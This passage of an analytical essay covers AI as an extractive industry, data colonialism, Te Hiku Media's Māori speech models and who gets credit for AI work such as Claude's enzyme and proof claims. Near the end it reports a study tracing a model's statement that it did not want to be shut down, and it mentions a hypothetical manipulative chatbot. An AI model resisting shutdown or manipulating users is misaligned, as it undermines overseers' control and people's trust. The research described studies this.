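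The system seems to have passed on the best workers' methods to everyone else, much as Taylor's slide rules did. The study didn't find that workers lost their jobs, but it couldn't measure the effect on total employment or wages. New workers benefited, and fewer of them quit. The best workers supplied much of what the system learned but gained little from it. They could even earn less if their bonuses depend on doing better than colleagues who have learned to answer as they do. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether companies should pay people for such data.

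## AI as an extractive industry and the comparison with colonialism

Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, argues that cobalt miners, content moderators and novelists all supply the same industry, though their complaints about technology companies differ. In her account, the AI industry takes minerals, labour and data through one supply chain, and most of the gains go to a few firms. Other critics go further and describe this system as colonial.

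### The supply chain of a smart speaker

Crawford and Joler (2018), in *Anatomy of an AI System*, begin with a woman who carries a sleeping child into a room and asks her Amazon Echo to turn on the hall lights. They then map what it took to carry out her request, from the ore in the ground to the dump where the speaker will end up. Their argument has four premises:

1. The system needs minerals, and extracting them does damage. Refining a ton of rare earth elements leaves about 75 cubic metres of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue.
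2. It needs labour at every stage, from mining and assembly to labelling training data. Much of this work is dangerous or badly paid.
3. It needs data from its users. Amazon keeps the woman's request and looks at what happens next. If she repeats or rewords it, Alexa, the Echo's software, probably misunderstood her. She is a customer, but she is also supplying material and checking the results.
4. The wealth from all this collects "in a very thin social layer".

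Crawford's *Atlas of AI* extends the argument from one device to the whole industry, which she says serves "the interests of the few at the expense of the many". In a talk about the book, reported in *Mining More Than Data* (Parsons, 2021), she gave the example of a US government collection of police photographs. The people in them couldn't refuse to be photographed when they were arrested, or to have the pictures used to train software.

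The premise about minerals is true, but some of the examples are poor. Crawford and Joler discuss lithium at length, but the Echo plugs into the wall and needs a battery only if the owner buys a portable base. By their own figures, a Tesla contains about seven kilograms of lithium and a smartphone less than eight grams, so a car contains at least 875 times as much as a phone. Crawford's warning that the world could run out of lithium by 2040 is therefore mainly about cars. AI puts more pressure on supplies of chips, electricity and, in some places, water than on supplies of lithium.

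To illustrate the fourth premise, Crawford and Joler compare Congolese cobalt miners, who earned about a dollar a day, with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who made an average of $275 million a day in early 2018. A child in the mines would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Bezos made in a day. But the figure for Bezos comes from an index of billionaires' wealth, so it rises with Amazon's share price and doesn't show how much he gained from cobalt. The share of an Echo's price that reaches the miner would be better evidence, but Crawford and Joler's own research suggests that it would be hard to find. Intel, which has more than 19,000 suppliers, took over four years to make sure that its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo.

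AI depends on mines and factories, as washing machines do, but Crawford and Joler argue that it differs from other consumer technology because it also needs huge amounts of human writing, images and video. The different kinds of extraction also affect one another. Chagnon, Hagolani-Albov and Hokkanen, in *Extractivism at Your Fingertips*, point out that collecting more data increases demand for devices, cables and data centres, and so for metals and energy. Looking at the whole supply chain can reveal harms that a narrower reform would miss. For example, getting consent from every author in a training set and paying them would not reduce the amount of copper the developer needs.

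But the wrongs differ. A miner may need safer tunnels, while a novelist may need the right to refuse the use of their work, and neither remedy would help the other person much.

### Hao's *Empire of AI* and its water figures

The journalist Karen Hao makes a related argument in *Empire of AI* (2025). According to the climate news outlet Drilled, she thinks companies such as OpenAI are building empires that, like earlier ones, depend on taking labour, energy, minerals, land and water. Her book combines a history of OpenAI with reporting from places that bear the burdens of AI, including Kenya, where workers labelled violent text for the company, and Cerrillos in Chile, where residents have spent years resisting a data centre proposed by Google.

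Water is a good test of Hao's argument because, unlike data, it is rival. A litre that evaporates while cooling a computer can't also come out of somebody's tap. In the first edition, Hao wrote that the data centre could need more than a thousand times as much water as the population of Cerrillos. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., questioned the figure, and Hao acknowledged a substantial error (Undark, 2025).

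Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that gave residents' water use in litres instead of cubic metres, a unit a thousand times larger. A quick check would have revealed the mistake, because the document implied that each of Cerrillos's roughly 88,000 residents used about 58 litres a year, or less than a glass a day. The correct unit gives about 159 litres a day.

The corrected comparison is:

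- Data centre: 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year
- Residents in 2019: about 5.10 billion litres
- Ratio: 5.33 / 5.10, or about 1.05

If Google took the full 169 litres a second it would have been allowed, the data centre would therefore use slightly more water than all the residents together. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, estimates that it would probably use about 22% as much water as the city, and 3% of what the municipal water system supplies. Hao replies that researchers disagree on how far actual use falls below the maximum, and that companies can ask for a higher limit later. Amazon asked for a 48% increase in the limit for three data centres in Aragon, Spain.

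The maximum is a reasonable figure for residents deciding whether to oppose a permit, since the permit would allow that much. Masley's estimate is more useful to someone who wants to know how much water data centres typically need.

Hao also changed "consume" to "use" in a sentence about AI's worldwide water demand, which could reach 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027, according to one estimate. Water use is the broader category because it includes water that a power station takes from a river for cooling and then returns. In a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026), Masley argues more generally that data centres don't use especially large amounts of resources.

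The correction makes Cerrillos look more like an ordinary dispute over local water, which a large factory could also have caused. A critic who calls it colonial has to point to something besides the amount of water, such as who made the decision and who would benefit. The correction doesn't affect what Hao reports about workers.

### What data colonialism means

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias have developed the comparison with colonialism furthest. Their book *The Costs of Connection* defines data colonialism as an emerging order in which companies appropriate human life so that they can continuously extract data from it for profit. In their sense, a shopping list typed into a Google app is data, unlike one written on a scrap of paper, because it enters a system that a company built to make money. Another example is an app that reminds people to drink water, which the novelist Sally Rooney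 tried after several fainting spells. Through the app, a company can profit from something as basic as her thirst.

They argue that the function of colonialism has continued. European empires seized land, minerals and labour on a huge scale, and the proceeds helped pay for industrial capitalism. Technology companies are now acquiring data on a comparable scale, which may also lead to a new kind of economy.

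Like Julie Cohen, Couldry and Mejias think that treating data as abundant and ownerless reflects a colonial assumption. In an interview with Anna D'Alton, they add that companies present themselves as the only ones who can make something useful of this data.

Couldry and Mejias also compare a website's terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquistadors read to indigenous people in the presence of a notary. The listeners had to accept Spanish rule or face violence, though they couldn't understand the declaration. Both texts produce a record of consent from people who haven't understood what they are agreeing to. The penalties for refusing are very different, though, since someone who rejects Facebook's terms just doesn't get an account. Couldry and Mejias answer that concentrated economic power now does what physical force did then. Their answer has some merit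 when a person needs an app for work, but much less when she wants to look at holiday photos.

Couldry and Mejias acknowledge the difference in violence. In their book, they write that nothing compares to slavery, and recall that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from it, objected to people calling every bad thing slavery. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they list other differences. Data colonialism has two main centres of power, China and the West, and it may disrupt people's ways of life less than historical colonialism did. They think it needs less physical violence because two centuries of capitalism have already created social relations it can build on.

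### Why they call the claim literal

When Jim Thatcher and two colleagues proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016, they meant it as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias say there is "nothing metaphorical" about their use of it. They worry that loose talk of decolonising the internet lets everyone pretend to be a victim and leaves the actual order in place. They also think the metaphor implies that capitalism alone explains what is happening. Historians such as Sven Beckert have argued that slavery and colonial plantations were central to capitalism's growth, so Couldry and Mejias want a theory that includes both capitalism and colonialism.

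Couldry and Mejias's position has since become less clear. Arun (2025), in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, reviews their later book, *Data Grab* (2024), and reports that they now deny making a "literal comparison" with historic colonialism and speak of a "new colonialism". These statements are compatible, because they think Facebook and the East India Company belong to the same category, though they don't think the two are alike in detail.

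Whether data extraction is a form of colonialism depends on what colonialism means. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argue that the methods of data collection aren't colonial because they involve no brutal physical violence, and that "data extractivism" is a better name. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial methods always varied and included law and science as well as guns. They see a few people's claim to the world's resources as the constant feature of colonialism.

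Couldry and Mejias are right about the variety of methods, but their definition is too broad. Standard Oil took control of most of Cleveland's refineries, and few people would call that colonialism. They could answer that colonialism also requires the taking to be illegitimate and to reorganise people's relations so that the loss comes to seem natural. But the enclosure of common fields in England, which English landowners imposed on English villagers, arguably meets both conditions. Colonialism usually also means that outsiders rule a people, often after taking their land. Facebook doesn't rule a user in London in that sense, even if she dislikes its terms.

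The claim is therefore literally true only if the definition of colonialism leaves out what many people consider central to it. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whose work Couldry and Mejias discuss, warned in 2017 of a "neocolonialism pitfall", the assumption that any unequal relationship between countries is colonial. He added that describing relationships this way can portray formerly colonised countries as passive victims.

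### Gudynas on extractivism and Gray on race

Eduardo Gudynas, a Uruguayan researcher who studies mining and development, has a similar objection about the word "extractivism". According to Chagnon and colleagues, he thinks that applying it to anything other than natural resources makes it less useful for describing and analysing the world, and so hinders the search for alternatives.

Alternatives to extraction would be harder to develop for data than for minerals. A country that wants to depend less on copper can limit exports, restore damaged land or leave some of the ore in the ground. None of these policies has an obvious equivalent for chat logs.

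Chagnon and colleagues reply that the way of thinking matters more than the particular resource, and that the digital economy and mining increasingly drive each other. But their list of digital extractivisms includes "gold farming", in which people play online games for very long hours to collect items to sell. A term that covers copper mines, private conversations and the sale of game items gives little guidance on what to do. The connection between data centres and mines is important, but people can describe it without calling both extractivism. Posada's use of the word for data work is easier to defend, because he writes about what particular communities in Latin America supply to richer countries.

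Catriona Gray objects that theories of extraction pay too little attention to race. In *More than Extraction* (2023), she calls comparisons between data and natural resources "inapt" and argues that they hide colonial relations that still exist. *Between Knowledge and Value*, her shorter essay for E-International Relations, explains that empires also used colonies to test techniques of government. Similarly, humanitarian organisations and governments have often tested new uses of data, such as biometric identification, on refugees and other displaced people.

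A shopper might give a fingerprint to unlock her phone, and an asylum seeker might give one to register at a border. The asylum seeker is in no position to refuse, and her fingerprint may help determine which country she can live in. A theory that counts only what was taken would miss these differences. Gray prefers the word "dispossession" because it draws attention to whose data an institution takes and what the institution does with it. A lender, for example, can profit by sorting people into good and bad risks, and the sorting may do more harm than the original collection.

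This is a strong objection to any theory that treats all data subjects alike. Couldry and Mejias partly accept it, saying that data colonialism can happen anywhere but its effects are worst where it overlaps with the legacy of historical colonialism. Crawford had suggested that the comparison could obscure aspects of that history, and they reply that it makes the continuities more visible.

Some critics also complain that the comparison puts rich and poor users in the same position. In the interview with D'Alton, Couldry and Mejias admit that they may benefit from the system themselves. They don't have to see violent videos on YouTube because a badly paid worker in the Philippines has removed them. This is fair, but it weakens the term. If a London professor and the moderator who protects him are both being colonised, we can't tell from the term which of them is worse off. For that we have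 to look at wages, citizenship and race, as Gray recommends.

Arun suggests that the new colonialism builds on the old one, whereas *Data Grab* describes them as running side by side. Her version makes the comparison most convincing where the same people have experienced both.

### How Te Hiku Media gathered Māori speech

The Māori of New Zealand have their own history of colonialism. Britain claimed the country in 1840, and from 1867 the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English. Some schools beat pupils who spoke te reo, the Māori language. After many Māori moved to the cities in the twentieth century, the share who spoke te reo fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. Hao described this history in *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (Pulitzer Center, 2022), an article on an unusual AI project.

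The project began at Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in the far north run by Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona. It had more than 20 years of recordings in te reo, including one of Jones's grandmother, who was born in the late nineteenth century. The local tribes let Jones digitise the archive. He and Mahelona didn't want to put it on Facebook or YouTube, whose terms would have given the companies broad rights over it, so Te Hiku built its own website.

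In 2016 Jones started interviewing native speakers in their nineties and wanted a transcript of each recording. Few people knew the language well enough to write one. Software could do it, but only after training on speech that somebody had already transcribed.

Te Hiku got round this by giving learners sentences to read aloud, which many could do even if they couldn't transcribe an elder's speech. The sentences together covered all the sounds of the language, and each recording would come with a correct transcript.

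It invited Māori groups, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, to compete for a $5,000 prize. In ten days in 2018, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours. The average recording lasted less than six seconds, and the average person contributed about seven minutes. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases, which would come to more than six hours if her recordings were of average length.

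Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and the first version was 86% accurate. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report later progress as a word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaces with wrong ones, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds, and N the number the person said. Te Hiku's error rate on its own test fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and it adopted a newer design. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports 92% accuracy for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes it with English. These percentages may come from different tests, so they can't be treated as a single trend.

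The station's staff sometimes rejected models that scored better. In the far north, speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier models had spelled such words correctly. A new version made fewer errors overall but turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". The language specialists wouldn't let Te Hiku release it until it had been retrained with more regional speech and worked again.

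A company looking only at the error rate would probably have released it. It would have worked better for most speakers but worse for members of the tribes that own the station.

### The offers and the licence

Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that large technology companies tried to buy the rights to Te Hiku's data after it had built its software, and that Te Hiku refused. The language app Duolingo wanted to build tools to market to Māori learners. Mahelona told Hao, "It's just like taking our land and selling it back to us."

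The objection applies even when a company offers to pay speakers who are free to decline. In Te Hiku's view, the language belongs to Māori collectively, so one speaker can't sell the right to use it. *Power to the People* (2022), a study of participation in AI, describes withholding data as a way for Māori to keep their autonomy.

Te Hiku lets others use its tools under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Users have to respect Māori values, stay within what contributors agreed to and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. Kukutai (2024) adds that the licence for Te Hiku's speech software forbids using it for surveillance, tracking or building other Māori language collections.

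Open-source programmers usually prefer to release everything, but Te Hiku, which runs the language platform Papa Reo, argues that most indigenous people don't have the resources to benefit from public data. Anyone could download 310 hours of speech without using it up, but a company with thousands of engineers can do far more with it than a radio station can.

In April 2022 Hao reported that no other organisation had used the licence and that it might be hard to enforce. By August, researchers consulting with Te Hiku had applied it to their own speech data in *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022). But a licence only binds people who ask for access or whom its owner can sue, and a company that copied Māori broadcasts from the open web might never read it.

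### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Te Hiku's licence is part of a wider movement for indigenous data sovereignty. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty* bases this sovereignty on indigenous peoples' inherent rights to their own data. In New Zealand, supporters also appeal to te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. Tahu Kukutai, a founder of the Māori data sovereignty network, told Hao that the demand has a long history. After wars in which the British killed thousands of Māori and confiscated their land, colonial officials counted the tribes to see how well assimilation was working.

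In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, set out four requirements known as the CARE principles:

- **Collective benefit:** indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should have a say in how others collect and use it.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should be able to show how it supports the people it comes from.
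- **Ethics:** those people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage.

The network meant the CARE principles to complement the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR is mostly about making data easy to share, while CARE is about who decides whether to share it and who benefits. Te Hiku's project fits CARE closely, though its founders drew on Māori custom and started before the network published the principles.

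### Is the problem collection or control?

Te Hiku paid very little for a great deal of data. The prize came to about $16 per hour of speech and went to one winner, so most contributors received nothing. If a large company had run the same competition, critics might well have called it extraction. The volunteers accepted these terms because they wanted the language to survive and trusted the station. Komene told Hao that Te Hiku had promised to act as a guardian while people kept ownership of their recordings.

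This suggests that many people who object to data extraction care more about control than about collection, or even pay. Jones expects Te Hiku will eventually have to work with large technology companies if Māori are to speak te reo to their phones. Some companies have accepted some community control over data in other cases. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project in which Google doesn't own the speech it collects and an indigenous committee advises on its use. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) reports that Microsoft agreed in 2024 to store data for New Zealand's Māori trustee within the country and under Māori rules.

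Control can't be the whole issue. The people in the police photographs that Crawford describes would probably rather not be in the collection at all than have a committee manage their pictures well. Te Hiku's licence forbids surveillance outright, so Te Hiku finds some uses unacceptable whoever is in charge.

It can also be hard to say who should have control. The technology writer Karaitiana Taiuru praises Te Hiku's work but notes that it had a conflict of interest when it criticised the translation company Lionbridge, since both were working on Māori speech. He thinks both were helping to revive the language. A more recent project is a computer voice modelled on a Māori speaker named Katipa. A researcher called Keegan is discussing guardianship of the voice with the three tribes she belongs to, and he thinks they should look after it "rather than the university".

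Most groups whose data goes into AI would find it harder to do what Te Hiku did. Māori have tribes, radio stations and enough speakers to record 310 hours of speech in ten days. The Makah, on the Pacific coast of North America, have about a dozen speakers of their language left, though Te Hiku's success persuaded two technologists to start work on speech recognition for it. Reddit's users have produced plenty of data, but they are millions of strangers with no comparable organization to represent them.

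Control over data also does nothing about mining, the first link in Crawford's chain. Te Hiku trains its models on a powerful computer that it bought at half price. Its licence protects the voice recordings but not the people who mined the metals in that computer.

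## Who gets credit for what AI does

Te Hiku knows who is speaking in its recordings and can thank them. A company that trains a model on trillions of words usually can't say whose work contributed to a particular answer. People who want credit for that work may also want different things.

Credit can mean being named, being paid or being counted as a cause. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to write a cover letter, and the letter opens with a short story about a mistake she caught on a night shift. The model tends to write such openings partly because a careers adviser posted a sample letter in 2014 that thousands of people imitated online, and partly because, years later, a rater paid $15 an hour compared two letters and preferred the one that began with a story.

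The nurse signs the letter, although she wrote none of it. The rater was paid a wage, but the nurse will never learn who the rater is, and the letter would probably have been the same without the rater's vote. The adviser may have influenced the letter more than any other single person, but he is neither named nor paid.

Payment and credit are separate. An adviser who started a fashion could be paid without anyone learning that he started it, and a person who rates AI responses could be named publicly without earning more. Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement pays authors, though no one has established that any particular book affected what Claude writes.

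### AI as collaboration between people

In The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I.* (2023), Jaron Lanier argues that large models are best understood as "an innovative form of social collaboration". He compares GPT-4 to a version of Wikipedia with far more data, blended using statistics. He thinks nobody can be sure whether the machine has a mind, so people may choose how to classify the software, and they will manage it better if they treat it as a tool.

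Lanier wants all three kinds of credit to go together. Suppose someone asks for an animated film of her children among talking cats in an oil-painted world. Under what he calls data dignity, software would work out which painters, cat portraitists and voice actors had most influenced the result. They would be acknowledged and might get paid. At first the scheme might leave out the billions of people who had only helped the model learn ordinary grammar. Lanier also wants to trace sources for safety. If a chatbot became manipulative, its developers could learn that it had drawn on a particular soap opera and adjust the training data.

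In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from social science, comparing models with markets and bureaucracies. A price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows it all, and a model summarises what people have written. For example, they argue that anyone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a statistician and one of the paper's four authors, wrote on his website that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

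AI models learn from material that other people supplied, but it doesn't follow that those people deserve the credit for what the models produce. Novelists also learn from other people's books, and readers still credit the novelist. Crediting the suppliers requires a further premise, that a model adds nothing comparable of its own. Farrell and colleagues supply one when they say that intelligent agents can act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and set new goals, while large models only sample and generate text and images. That was easier to defend in early 2025 than it is now that models run experiments, notice odd results and investigate them.

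### The case for naming the machine

"Retrieval" is the wrong word for finding a proof that nobody had ever written down. Some researchers conclude that a system that produces new results should count as an author. Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. One argument for crediting AI this way is honesty. A professor would be wrong to leave a student off a paper if she had supplied the decisive steps of a proof, and leaving out a program that did the same misleads readers in much the same way.

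Comparing AI to a market explains new results better than comparing it to information retrieval. A price can contain information that no single trader had, and nobody lists the stock exchange as an author. But mathematicians now ask models every day to try a different approach to a step in a proof, which nobody can ask of a stock exchange.

Journals have mostly refused to list AI as an author. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it wouldn't accept a language model as an author, because authors answer for their work. A language model such as Claude can't lose a job or repay a grant if a paper turns out to be wrong. It can't gain much from praise either. A citation may help a student find a job, but praise for Claude mainly advertises Anthropic, which sells access to it.

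A statement of who did what would disclose the model's role honestly without making it an author. Many journals already ask which author designed a study, which ran it and which wrote it up. They could also ask which of these tasks software did, and the statement could name people whom author lists usually omit.

### ImageNet's unnamed workers

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, and five colleagues presented in 2009. Li first thought of paying students $10 an hour to assemble it, but calculated that this would take 90 years, according to a 2017 Quartz history of the project. The team instead turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks.

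A worker saw a definition, such as one for "Burmese cat", and a set of candidate photographs from the web, and clicked on those that matched. Several people judged each photograph. Software collected more votes for categories where people often disagreed, so "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat". Li later put the number of workers at about 49,000, in 167 countries. The full collection has about 14 million images, fewer than 300 per worker.

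In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The result persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks. Researchers know the names of the three people who built the network and the six who wrote the ImageNet paper, but not the names of the workers who labelled the images or most of the photographers who took them. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Emily Denton and colleagues (2021) found that the main texts about ImageNet make some kinds of data labour invisible.

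Together, these workers were as necessary as the network, though hardly any made a difference individually, since another would have taken the task within minutes. They probably went unnamed because Mechanical Turk identified workers to their clients by a code, so the researchers had no names to print. The size of the group doesn't explain the omission, since a 2015 physics paper on the mass of the Higgs boson lists 5,154 authors, and a website could hold ten times as many. Some workers may have preferred to be anonymous, but the system gave them no easy way to choose.

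### A struggle for recognition

Some data workers want their names known. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 companies that provide data work, with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, and includes a survey of 81 workers. It describes the workers' campaign as a "struggle for recognition", a phrase from the philosopher Axel Honneth, who argues that people's sense of their own worth depends partly on the esteem that others show for their work. On this account, the moderators want others to treat moderation as a skilled occupation, with pay and career prospects to match, and don't reject the work itself.

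Of the 63 workers who answered a question about problems at work, 56 mentioned low pay, 54 emotional stress and 52 fear of reprisal for speaking up. Limited career prospects came up 43 times and strict confidentiality agreements 42 times. The last two are probably connected, because a moderator who isn't allowed to say what she worked on will struggle to use that experience to get a better job.

The sample can't represent the continent. Nearly everyone who gave a location was in Kenya, 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama, and 83% of respondents were out of work. The survey is better evidence of what former moderators in Nairobi resent than of conditions across 43 countries.

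Pidoux and colleagues list abilities that employers fail to recognise, including resilience and willingness to be available for long hours. Being available for long hours is an odd thing to celebrate. Of those surveyed, 44% had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61% said they worked that long. Someone who regularly stays late needs overtime pay or a shorter day more than praise for her flexibility. Resilience is more plausibly a skill, but an employer could use the idea to hire tougher people instead of providing the psychological support that 47 of the 63 said they lacked.

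The study does credit moderators by name. Five of its eight authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union, and the paper lists the jobs they held. But their position is still insecure. Problems with the local government have kept the union from registering, the industry has blacklisted several of its spokespeople, and at least three have no stable job.

### The enzyme in the virus

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and flagged a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, beside a long run of repeated DNA. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial defence system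 that became a gene-editing tool, as a run of repeats.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the team had known about the repeats for more than a year but hadn't published. The team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

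Some coverage made this sound like an accusation. Anadolu Ajansı said in the headline of *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) that Mestre suspected he had trained the AI. In Hunt's CNN story, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

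Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biologists can't see those transcripts. No one has shown that such published work exists, and scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first. But this doesn't answer Mestre, who never said he had published. The statement about transcripts does answer him, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure that it may train on the chats of users who allow it. Anthropic may have meant only the version of Claude that did the search.

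Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence of independent discovery. It describes session records in which Claude read the DNA itself and noticed the unusual repeats. These records make it less likely that the model was repeating something Mestre's team had typed, but earlier text could still have made it more inclined to find such a pattern interesting.

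Anthropic's own statements give some support to Mestre's suspicion about human guidance. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. But Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by an analysis that "the authors directed" while Claude wrote and ran the code. Its title credits autonomous AI agents with the discovery, but all six listed authors are people who work for Anthropic.

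Other biologists doubted that there was much to take credit for. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many in the field knew about these systems. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), describes a viral post arguing that spotting a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic doesn't yet know what its system does. The history of CRISPR supports the post's argument. A Japanese team noticed the repeats in 1987, but a 2020 Nobel Prize went to two scientists who had turned the system into a tool for editing genes.

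Mestre has stopped using Claude. If Anthropic's account is true, he lost priority to a faster competitor, as scientists often do, but if it is false, he helped to train that competitor.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

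Writers divided the credit differently. The newsletter Understanding AI ran the headline "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", which mentions the person and the company but not the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named the model first in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who checked the result, called it the "Alpöge/Claude proof".

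Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, is more informative than any of these. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Journals could require statements like this, which identify both contributors and roughly what each did. Unlike the enzyme announcement, this one came from a person who gave up some of the credit.

That account would be hard to turn into percentages of credit. Counting lines would be useless, because a version posted five days later has 76,000, less than half a percent as many as the earlier version. Asking who was necessary doesn't settle it either, because Alpöge might never have finished without Claude, while Claude might have managed alone or might have needed another mathematician to guide it. Anthropic paid for the model and the computing, and its reputation gains whether people praise Claude or Alpöge.

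The headlines leave out the people who wrote Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Hundreds of contributors, many of them volunteers, have translated definitions and theorems into Lean so that others can build on them. In *Formalizing Zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), David Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe adding the functions that the Riemann hypothesis is about, and a formal statement of the hypothesis. A computer can check a proof of that statement, but people have to make sure the statement matches what Riemann meant.

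Mathlib is free, so nobody owes its contributors a fee. Naming them would be fairly easy, since its files list their authors at the top. If the proof builds on Mathlib, as large Lean projects normally do, a program could list every library theorem it uses and look up who wrote each one. The list wouldn't show which theorems were important, since the fact that a + b equals b + a may appear thousands of times without having helped anyone think of the proof.

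Prize money may complicate the question of credit later. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The institute can also share the prize with people whose earlier work the solution crucially depends on. Lean can identify the theorems that the finished proof uses, but not the papers that gave Claude its ideas.

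### Tracing an answer to its sources

Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples influenced a model's output. Lanier's proposal depends on something similar. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), the note to a talk he gave, calls it a "provenance calculation mechanism".

The obvious method is to remove the careers adviser's sample letter, train the model again and see whether the nurse's letter changes. Nobody will spend many millions of dollars on that. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. They ask how the output would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

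influence of document z on output y = −∇f(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's error on the document, and ∇L(z) is how that error changes as the model's internal numbers change. The term f(y) is the log probability of the output, and ∇f(y) is how that changes with the same numbers. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the error on the training data as a whole curves as those numbers change.

Suppose a model has a single internal number, and raising that number by one unit adds 0.5 to the log-probability of opening with a story. The adviser's letter has a gradient of −2, meaning that the model's error on the letter falls as the number rises, and H is 4. The influence is −0.5 × ¼ × (−2) = 0.25, so a second copy of the letter would multiply the probability by about 1.28. In a real model, one document's influence would be far smaller.

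For a real model, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models with up to 52 billion internal numbers in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They traced a response in which a model said it didn't want to be shut down. A small model had drawn on irrelevant text with similar phrases, while the largest had drawn on material about survival and AIs with humanlike emotions. Influence was usually spread over many documents. The team scored only a selection of the training documents, because scoring all of them would take about as much computation as training the model. It studied models before post-training, so the results don't cover the influence of people like the rater.

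The estimates can also be wrong. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Zhe Li and colleagues tested them on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. Approximating H introduces errors. More fundamentally, a change in a model's internal numbers doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour.

OLMoTrace takes a simpler approach. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle that publishes the training data of its OLMo models. When a model gives an answer, the tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in that data, keeps those containing the least common words, and shows the documents they came from. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that it can search more than four trillion tokens in a few seconds. It needs an enormous index but no heavy computation for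 each document.

The tool measures shared wording, and Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer. If the nurse's letter contains the phrase "I am writing to apply for the position of", the tool might find thousands of sources, none of them important. It also can't find the adviser's text as a source if the adviser's idea appears in the letter in new words.

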